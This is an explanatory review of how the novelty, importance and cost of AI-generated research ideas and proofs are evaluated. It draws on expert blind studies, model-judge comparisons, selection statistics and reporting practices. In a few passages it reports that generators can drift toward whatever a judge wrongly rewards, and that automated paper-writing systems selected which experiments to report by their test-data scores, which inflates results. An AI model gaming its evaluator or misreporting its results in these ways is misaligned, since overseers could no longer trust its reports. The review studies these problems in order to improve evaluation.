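The versions that aimed for novelty were also wrong more often. A false law can easily be missing from 70 papers, because the researchers who wrote them had no reason to propose it. The 34% is a rough figure, because later papers tested only 34 of the laws in that group. Some of the untested laws may still be correct, as in other time-slicing tests.

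## Can experts or language models judge novelty and importance?

Every novelty check in the previous section requires judging how similar an idea can be to earlier work and still count as new. Developers usually leave that judgment to a language model and compare its answers with those of experts. But experts are an unreliable standard, because they often disagree about which ideas are new, and their scores can change a lot once somebody has tried the ideas out.

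### A blind comparison

Much of the later work starts from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a study in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The study recruited 49 NLP researchers to write one research idea each and 79 to review ideas without knowing their source. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. The writers, mostly PhD students, had ten days and received $300 each, and the five with the best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

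The machine's ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same generator whose novelty filter removed only 1% of proposals. For each of seven topics, such as bias or factuality, the agent looked up papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by a model. Reviewers saw 49 ideas by people, 49 that the agent ranked highest, and 49 that Si picked by hand from the agent's output.

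The team matched the topics, gave everyone the same template and had a language model rewrite all the ideas in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the machine's ideas from the people's were right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The average scores, from 1 to 10, were:

| | People's ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
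| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty held up whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The difference in feasibility was far from statistically significant, although later papers such as *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) summarize the study as finding AI ideas "less feasible".

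The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the study compared fairly typical human ideas with machine ideas chosen as the best of thousands. All but about 200 of the 4,000 machine ideas per topic were near-duplicates of an earlier one, even though the prompt listed the titles of previous ideas and asked the model not to repeat them.

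Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves and testing whether the ideas one half ranked in the top and bottom quarters matched the other half's scores. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 66.0% in an experiment at the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR 2024, so reviewers agree more about finished papers than about ideas alone.

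Random disagreement mostly cancels out over 298 reviews, so it doesn't undermine the averages, but one reviewer's score is weak evidence about one idea. If reviewers all tended to miss the same things, averaging would not correct the error. The reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each review, and in 80 of the reviews they linked to earlier papers to dispute an idea's novelty. In Gupta and Pruthi's search for plagiarism, seven of 36 new proposals from the same agent had confirmed sources.

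### After a hundred hours of work

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They worked for an average of 103 hours and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind.

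| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' earlier lead. The AI ideas finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects this difference could be chance, so the follow-up doesn't show that the human ideas were better. Careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain their larger drop, because reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both groups.

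The drop in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment can't change whether somebody had the idea before. The second group of reviewers spent longer on each project and may have noticed more overlap with earlier work, or a disappointing result may have made the idea itself seem less original. Novelty and excitement scores correlated at 0.72 in the first study, which suggests that reviewers don't separate the two well.

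### Studies with newer models

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers published through 2025. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 real papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was small for presentation (58 against 63) and large for expected success (50 against 71). DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on expected success.

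The proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers trailed by 26 points on expected success, compared with 15 points for those that had one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities people overlooked.

That may be too strong. The reviewers guessed "AI" for 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, so the blinding largely failed, and some may have marked down work they thought was machine-generated. The papers were also a selected sample, because their authors had already run the experiments and could drop what failed. The six models were mostly small or open-weight, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

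Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses about the central puzzles in recent preprints from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then asked each preprint's authors to rate five of the hypotheses about their own puzzle, and 6,749 scientists responded.

The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. The lower novelty ratings make sense, because the scientists had already proposed something similar. But they were more willing to adopt these hypotheses, so a scientist's enthusiasm is a biased measure of quality. How likely the scientists thought a hypothesis was to be true affected their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did.

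Other expert panels have given much higher novelty ratings. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts rated 88% of one system's hypotheses as moderately or strongly novel and 4% as not novel. These ratings are hard to interpret without knowing how the same experts would rate hypotheses written by people.

### Model judges against experts

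Si and colleagues also tested model judges on the ideas that human reviewers had placed in the top and bottom quarters. The best, a Claude 3.5 judge that compared ideas in pairs, was right 53.3% of the time. The automated reviewer in the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, was right 43.3% of the time. The human reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, so even a good judge could not be expected to score high against their ratings. The same Claude judge correctly told accepted from rejected ICLR papers 71.4% of the time.

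Bao and colleagues compared three model judges with a far larger set of scientists' ratings, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any question. The models gave nearly everything an upper-middling score, and encouraging them to use the extremes barely changed this. On pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently for novelty, existing judges did about as well as chance.

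The team then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' own ratings. It picked the hypothesis the scientists rated more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs, so expert taste has some consistency that a model can learn. But the model learned which ideas look new to specialists, who may not know of an old paper that already contains the idea.

Purpose-built judges do not reliably beat general models. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a novelty scorer whose correlation with expert ratings was 0.384 on 93 ideas, compared with 0.385 for the general-purpose GPT-5 Mini. A sensible explanation also does not make a model's verdict trustworthy. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compares models with experts on 1,381 ideas and finds that the models' reasons closely resemble the experts', but their scores differ considerably.

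### Five chances against one

The sharpest critique of model judges, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), concerns research questions, which are simpler to judge than full proposals. The study used models to reconstruct the questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. It gave six models the earlier work that each question drew on and asked each model for five questions of its own. For 50 cases, two experts and two model judges compared the original question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious.

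| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Gemini's 82% is close to what chance would produce, so it is little evidence of a preference for machine-written text. GPT-5.5 had five questions in each comparison and the authors had one. A judge that scored all six at random, with no ties, would give the top score to one of GPT-5.5's questions five times in six, or 83% of the time.

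The experts' verdicts are therefore better evidence than the models'. The experts mostly preferred the authors' question, even to the best of five. But there were only two experts, and they agreed with each other in 60% of cases. Each expert agreed with each model in 22% to 40% of cases.

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, like small changes to one of the background papers. Gemini detected this when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3 for staying close to a source, it rated GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. But it evidently did not count this against GPT-5.5's questions when asked about novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that model-written peer reviews concentrate on technical validity and emphasize novelty less than experts' reviews do.

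Embedding distance would also have given the wrong result, because by that measure the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated questions were.

### One sentence in a prompt

A judge can also give inconsistent judgments. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected top-rated ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers agreed were original. One test paired these papers with papers that reviewers had called unoriginal, and another paired them with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. The researchers assumed that the generated idea was always less novel. To check this, they had a computer science professor judge 30 pairs blind, including 25 that their best model judge had got wrong, and the professor chose the human idea every time.

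In one version of the prompt, the judge was told that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and was asked to identify the novel one. Another version didn't mention the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second version, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on the team's assumption about which idea was better, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

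Mentioning reviewers may have turned the task into spotting the real conference paper, which a model might recognize by its style. The team tested this by rewriting all the ideas in a common format. The instability grew, so style can't be the main explanation.

The usual ways to improve the judges helped little. More reasoning helped slightly in some cases and hurt slightly in others, and searching the literature helped only some judges. Two dedicated judges, including the novelty judge from the second version of the AI Scientist, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

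This matters most when developers use a judge to show that their generator beats an earlier one. In such comparisons, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger system's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, enough to turn a 60–40 win into a 31–69 loss.

### Choosing ideas with a weak judge

Some developers have the model that generates hypotheses also rate their novelty. *SciNets* (Dubey, 2026) describes a system that builds a network of concepts from at most ten papers per question and uses a language model to turn paths through the network into hypotheses. The prompt tells the model to write novel hypotheses and to give each one a novelty score from 0 to 1 in the same output. The scores were about 0.8.

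Dubey acknowledges that these are the model's own assessments and no substitute for expert ratings or experiments. A model that has just followed an instruction to be novel will probably describe the result as novel. The 0.8 would be stronger evidence if well-known ideas, added at the scoring stage, had scored much lower.

A separate judge avoids this circularity, but choosing the top-scoring idea still exaggerates how good it is. Suppose that judge scores and expert scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r*. If a program generates *n* ideas and keeps the one the judge likes best, then on average

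judge's score of the winner = *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean

experts' score of the winner = *r* × *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws. For 200 ideas, *m*ₙ is about 2.75. With *r* = 0.35, the highest correlation in the study by Bao and colleagues, the winner is only about 0.96 standard deviations above the mean by the experts' standard. The judge reports nearly three times the real improvement.

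In one small comparison, only 17 of the 49 ideas appeared in both the model's ranking and Si's own picks. Si's picks averaged higher on every measure, though some of the differences were tiny.

Training a generator to score well with a judge is riskier than using the judge to choose among the generator's ideas, because the generator can drift toward whatever the judge wrongly rewards. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against trivial contributions from the prompt, every judge got worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones, but mostly not at comparing human ideas with each other. Without the warning, a generator could probably raise its score by combining known methods, much as Eurisko's H59 gained Worth without finding anything.

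Developers could not detect this from the judge's past agreement with experts, because that agreement was measured on ideas written before the training. They would need experts to rate a new random sample of ideas written afterwards.

### Peer review of the AI Scientist

Peer review is a more realistic test, since reviewers see a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Chris Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that thinks up an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

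The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result is consistent with papers of ordinary workshop quality or somewhat worse. People had also chosen which three papers to submit.

The workshop was a poor test of novelty because it invited papers about methods that unexpectedly failed. The successful paper reported that a training technique did not help. It also credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it, a mistake the team later pointed out.

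Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the first version of the AI Scientist in 2025. They found that its literature check labeled established techniques as novel and that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Later versions are better at running experiments, but the second version's novelty judge performed poorly, which suggests that it still mistook established techniques for novel ones.

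### Importance, and who would have found it next

Importance is harder to judge than novelty because it depends on what happens afterwards. Expert forecasts are the only immediately available measure. The follow-up study by Si and colleagues tested such forecasts directly, and the reviewers did badly. They expected the AI ideas to be considerably more effective than the human ones, but the experiments did not confirm this. Scores given before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, and among the AI ideas, proposals that scored higher for excitement tended to lead to papers that scored lower.

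Experts can judge novelty and importance more reliably when they have a finished proof. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that the model's strategy surprised specialists because it did not begin by restating the problem in terms of probability, as they always had. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

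HindSight uses citations to score ideas, but citations take years to accumulate and depend on how many people work in a field. Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity attracted little notice until 1900. Researchers also cite papers to refute them.

Use in later work is better evidence of importance, because somebody has to rely on the result. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was important by this measure within months, since mathematicians used related techniques against a version of the sum-product conjecture. But the measure misses results that end a line of work, such as an experiment showing that a drug target is useless.

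None of these measures takes account of how soon someone else would have found the same thing. If a result appears at time *t*, would otherwise have appeared at time *T*, and brings a steady benefit *v* per year, then

contribution = *v* × (*T* − *t*)

A result worth 10 units a year contributes 5 units if it arrives six months early, while a result worth 1 unit a year contributes 30 if nobody else would have found it for 30 years.

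Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Navier–Stokes proof 73 days after OpenAI's. Their proof uses no outside force, which is the same as a force of zero, so it also answers OpenAI's question. If OpenAI's work didn't affect when they finished, OpenAI's agents brought the answer forward by 73 days. The true figure could be longer or shorter, because OpenAI's announcement may have hurried the two mathematicians or given them ideas.

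If Price hadn't found this result, the next person to find it might have been another user of the same model. Problem 1196 had been open since 1966, so people working without the model might have needed many more years to solve it. But once the model was available, anyone could have asked it the same question. The model may have brought the solution forward by decades, while Price's use of it may have done so by only weeks.

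This way of measuring importance conflicts with HindSight's. An idea that matches a paper published two months later scores well on HindSight, even though it could have brought the work forward by only two months. An idea that nobody else would have had for decades scores zero.

### Solved problems as a proxy

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. Their central claim, quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark.

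The view of mathematics behind this predates current models. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise says the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

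The medallists' argument is partly about measurement. When people solved a famous problem, they had usually found a new method, so the solution was good evidence of new understanding. A solution is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine that can try thousands of approaches and write a proof too long for anyone to read, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues the other side in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though its proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. An AI proof may take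 many people to interpret, but so have some human proofs. Nguyen works for one of the companies the medallists criticize, but the example is fair. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, also published his reasons for not signing.

The unit distance result partly supports both sides. Mathematicians quickly learned from a machine's solution, as Nguyen would expect, but much of what they learned came from work they did themselves after the announcement. A benchmark that counts solved problems would give the same score if nobody had done that work.

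## How should a whole stream of generated hypotheses be scored?

A generator can produce thousands of hypotheses in a day, and readers usually see only the few that its developers liked best. Those few are weak evidence about the generator. Their scores exaggerate their quality, for the reason given in the previous section, and they can't show how often the generator repeats itself or how much work each success took.

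### The best of a thousand

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 hypotheses. The top score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, even if the scores are pure noise. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if the correlation between score and true quality is 0.3, the top-scoring hypothesis has an expected quality of 0.3 × 3.24, about one standard deviation above the mean. That is roughly the quality of the 165th-best hypothesis in the batch. The chance that the top-scoring hypothesis is among the ten best is about 8%.

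The batch contains an idea whose quality is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but that idea typically ranks only about 165th by score. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's score and the winner's own true value from the gap between that score and the best true value available. In this example, the top score is a fair estimate of the best idea's quality but a very poor estimate of the quality of the idea that received it.

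Improving the judge helps more than generating more ideas. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, generating 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality of the top-scored idea from 0.97 to 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping 1,000 ideas and raising the correlation to 0.4 brings it to 1.30.

Hu and Tang (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026) measured this inflation in a setting where they could check the true quality. They had fairly small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.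 With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The prompt optimizer GEPA had the same problem. With 16 questions, its own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on one task, where the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 6.2 points on another, where the program had become slightly worse.

Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. With hypotheses, new judges could similarly rate the winners mixed in with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is more useful for judging the generator, because nobody selected the hypotheses in it.

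### Value and novelty over a hundred rounds

Zhao and colleagues score every proposal in a run. In the experiment described earlier, each of six models had 100 rounds to improve a program. With *N* rounds, the three kinds of measure are

*V* = (*v*₁ + … + *v*_*N*) / *N*

*P* = (*n*₁ + … + *n*_*N*) / *N*

*H* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*_*N*) / *N*

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the system kept the change in round *i*, which it did only if the program improved. *n*ᵢ is 1 if the proposal is new to the run by the strict rule (variables and values) or the loose one (variables only), and *h*ᵢ is 1 if the model's output credits no outside source for the proposal. Each is 0 otherwise.

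| Model | *V* | *P*, strict | *P*, loose | *H* | Rounds on the same variables as the last | Rounds returning to older variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.40 | – | 21 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 9 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 24 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 | – | 64 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 16 | 36 |
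| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 22 | 36 |

The last two columns show that low novelty can come from different behaviors. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting whatever it had just adjusted, at one point for 13 rounds in a row. DeepSeek V4 Pro varied what it worked on but kept returning to areas it had already tried.

Of these measures, loose novelty had the strongest positive correlation with how much a model improved the program by the end (0.79). With only six models and several measures tested, that could be chance (*p* = 0.063). Proposals with a new set of variables made up 37% of all rounds but produced 62.8% of the total improvement. However, every run starts with nothing tried, so new sets of variables are more common early on, when improvements are also probably easier to find. Zhao and colleagues plan an experiment that forces some runs to explore more widely, which would help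 separate the effect of novelty from the effect of timing.

*V* has a different weakness in that it gives a tiny improvement the same credit as a large one. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of kept changes and the lowest loose novelty. A generator rewarded for *V* alone could score well by making small, safe adjustments indefinitely.

### How far apart the ideas are

Counting repeats requires a yes-or-no rule for when two ideas are the same. Spread measures avoid this by using distances between embeddings. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that proposes and tests hypotheses about how AI models work. To compare its range of ideas with those of Claude Code and the AI Scientist, they had each system write 140 hypotheses in each of four subject areas. All three used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in spread would have to come from the software around the model.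 If **h**₁, …, **h**ₙ are the embeddings of *n* hypotheses and **c** is their average, the spread is

*D* = (|**h**₁ − **c**| + … + |**h**ₙ − **c**|) / *n*

Mechanist uses a knowledge graph, a linked database of findings from 13,000 studies. When Wang and colleagues removed the graph, the same number of hypotheses had a smaller spread, and the spread stopped growing sooner. This is decent evidence that the graph widens the search, but it doesn't show how Mechanist compares with the other two systems.

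A few ideas can produce a large spread. Suppose a generator writes one idea 70 times and another idea 70 times, and the two are 2 units apart. Every hypothesis is 1 unit from the average, so *D* is 1. A generator that writes 140 different ideas, evenly spaced along the line between those two, gets a *D* of only about 0.5. A few irrelevant hypotheses would also raise the score. Developers who report spread should also report the number of distinct ideas.

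Language models have a poor record on both. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalyzed four studies and found that the models' ideas were more alike than people's in all four, by every measure it used. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to them. In one study, 42 students wrote 774 ideas between them while GPT-3 alone wrote 781, and a single student asked for that many might also have repeated ideas.

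### Predicting whether the next idea will be new

Developers also need to know when to stop a generator. Most of the machine's ideas in the study by Si and colleagues were near-duplicates, so much of the later output was wasted. The Good–Turing estimate gives a warning of this. It came out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking work with I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The rule is

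chance that the next idea is new ≈ ideas that have appeared exactly once ÷ all ideas so far

Here are 100 invented ideas, sorted by how often each appeared:

| Times an idea appeared | Number of such ideas | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 4 | 60 |

The batch of 100 outputs contains 34 different ideas, 20 of which appear exactly once, so the next output has about a 20% chance of being a new idea. This is because the next output is about as likely to be new as a randomly chosen output is to differ from the other 99, and 20 of the 100 do. Using 34% would overestimate the chance, because that share includes early outputs that were new because little had come before them. The 20% estimate is rough, and with these counts a 95% interval runs from about 8% to 32%.

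By this estimate, if each output costs $1 to generate, the next new idea will cost about $5. That cost rises as ideas that appear only once become rarer.

*Forking* (2026) gives the exact version, which holds when the outputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption fails if the generator learns from its results or sees a list of its earlier ideas. The definition of "the same idea" also matters a great deal. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, at least 92 of GPT-5.5's 100 proposals appeared only once under the strict definition, but at most 21 did under the loose one, though these proposals were not independent draws.

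A high estimate means the next idea will probably be new to this generator, though it may not be new to the world. A low estimate doesn't mean the subject is exhausted, because a different prompt may lead to other ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), which uses a related method that ecologists developed for counting fish in a pond, points out that the method estimates only how many ideas one prompting technique can reach.

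### What a success costs

A stream of ideas is only useful if some of them hold up, and the most informative single number is probably

cost per confirmed new result = (cost of every attempt + cost of checking) ÷ confirmed new results

Published figures often leave out failures. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, reports average cost only for successful runs. All 16 of its runs on Erdős problem 125 failed, so that average is undefined for the problem.

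The choice makes a large difference. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, at an average of $10 each. But failed attempts typically ran to the $50 limit, and if all 345 did, the total cost was about $18,700. The table compares this with *FrontierMath Erdős*.

| Test | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost of all attempts, per conjecture settled |
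|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 | about $127 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, main experiment, GPT-6 Astra | $233 | about $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts, GPT-6 Astra | $326 | more than $44,000 |

The last figure is on the high side, because it includes repeated attempts at conjectures that the model had already settled.

None of these figures includes people's time, which can easily be the larger cost. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 hypotheses at $2 each and a filter passes 100. Experts spend five hours on each of the 100, at $100 an hour, and confirm that four are correct and new. The total cost is $52,000, or $13,000 per confirmed result, and generation accounts for only about 4% of the total.

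A cost figure means little without the number of failed attempts, as OpenAI's August 2026 release shows. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the release "a selection of ten results". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would take about $2,000 worth of tokens. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, misread this as the cost of each solution, but correctly noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. If OpenAI tried 500 problems at $200 each to get these ten results, each result would have cost $10,000.

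### A complete report

A developer who wanted outsiders to be able to judge a generator would publish five things. Each has at least a partial precedent:

| What to report | What it guards against | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Every output, logged before anyone judges it | Choosing the best run afterwards | *FrontierMath Erdős* fixed its 68 conjectures in advance and counted the failures |
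| Counts at each filter | Successes without a total | Google DeepMind's count from 700 open problems down to four apparently new answers |
| Reviewer hours | Hiding the cost of checking | Si and colleagues' figure of about 32 minutes per review |
| Cost per confirmed new result | Leaving out failed attempts | *FrontierMath Erdős*, which gives the cost of all attempts |
| A date for re-checking novelty | Rediscoveries that come to light later | OpenAI's public file of changes to its October manuscripts |

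Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, provide direct evidence for the value of the log. They tested two systems that run experiments and write papers. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which inflates the results much as picking the best of 1,000 does. A language model acting as auditor detected such flaws with 51% accuracy, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and with 74% accuracy when it had the logs and code.

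Logs also preserve failures that other people can use. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that researchers used to leave failures unpublished because finding a record of one took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this by making such records easy to search.

A count is useful only if it is clear what was counted, and this was unclear for Eurisko's 200 interesting concepts. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating DeepMind's 13 useful answers from 700 problems as a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions the system found in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

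OpenAI's October release was better documented than its August release. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. If each group covers one problem, the claimed progress covers about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted, though some of it may be partial or wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a single sign error and two others because they relied on it. Counting groups is therefore safer than counting manuscripts. The company recorded the withdrawals in its public file, which could also record rediscoveries.

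The five items leave out some information that mathematicians want. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, includes human help among the details that AI developers often don't disclose, so a report should also contain the prompts and any hints. He adds that no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of the AI proofs on sites such as the Erdős problems database. Reporting zero reviewer hours would be informative in such cases.

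The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, asked the field how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A complete report would name someone who meets that standard. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. When outsiders can't use a model, they can't randomly sample its output themselves, and the company's log is the only record of its failures.

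Even perfect logs from every company would not give the total number of attempts. As Epoch AI notes, anyone can try an Erdős problem with a chatbot, and nobody counts the hobbyists who failed.

### Many small results or a few large ones

By the figures above, settling one conjecture from *FrontierMath Erdős* cost about as much as settling 80 from OEIS Open. Bloom chose the Erdős conjectures, though, so that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention, and for 47% of them the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. A score that only counts results would favor settling OEIS conjectures even if one Erdős solution were worth a thousand OEIS solutions.

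Low success rates are also harder to measure. Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10% on similar problems. At $300 per attempt, a solution would cost between roughly $3,000 and $80,000. The rate for OEIS Open is much more precise because it is based on 147 successes.

A developer could reasonably give each kind of problem its own budget and report the results separately. With $10,000 for each, at the observed rates, the developer would settle about 79 OEIS conjectures. The same amount would pay for 33 attempts at Erdős problems, which would settle one on average but have about a 37% chance of settling none. A sponsor who stopped the Erdős work after one budget settled nothing would therefore often be abandoning a generator that was performing as expected.
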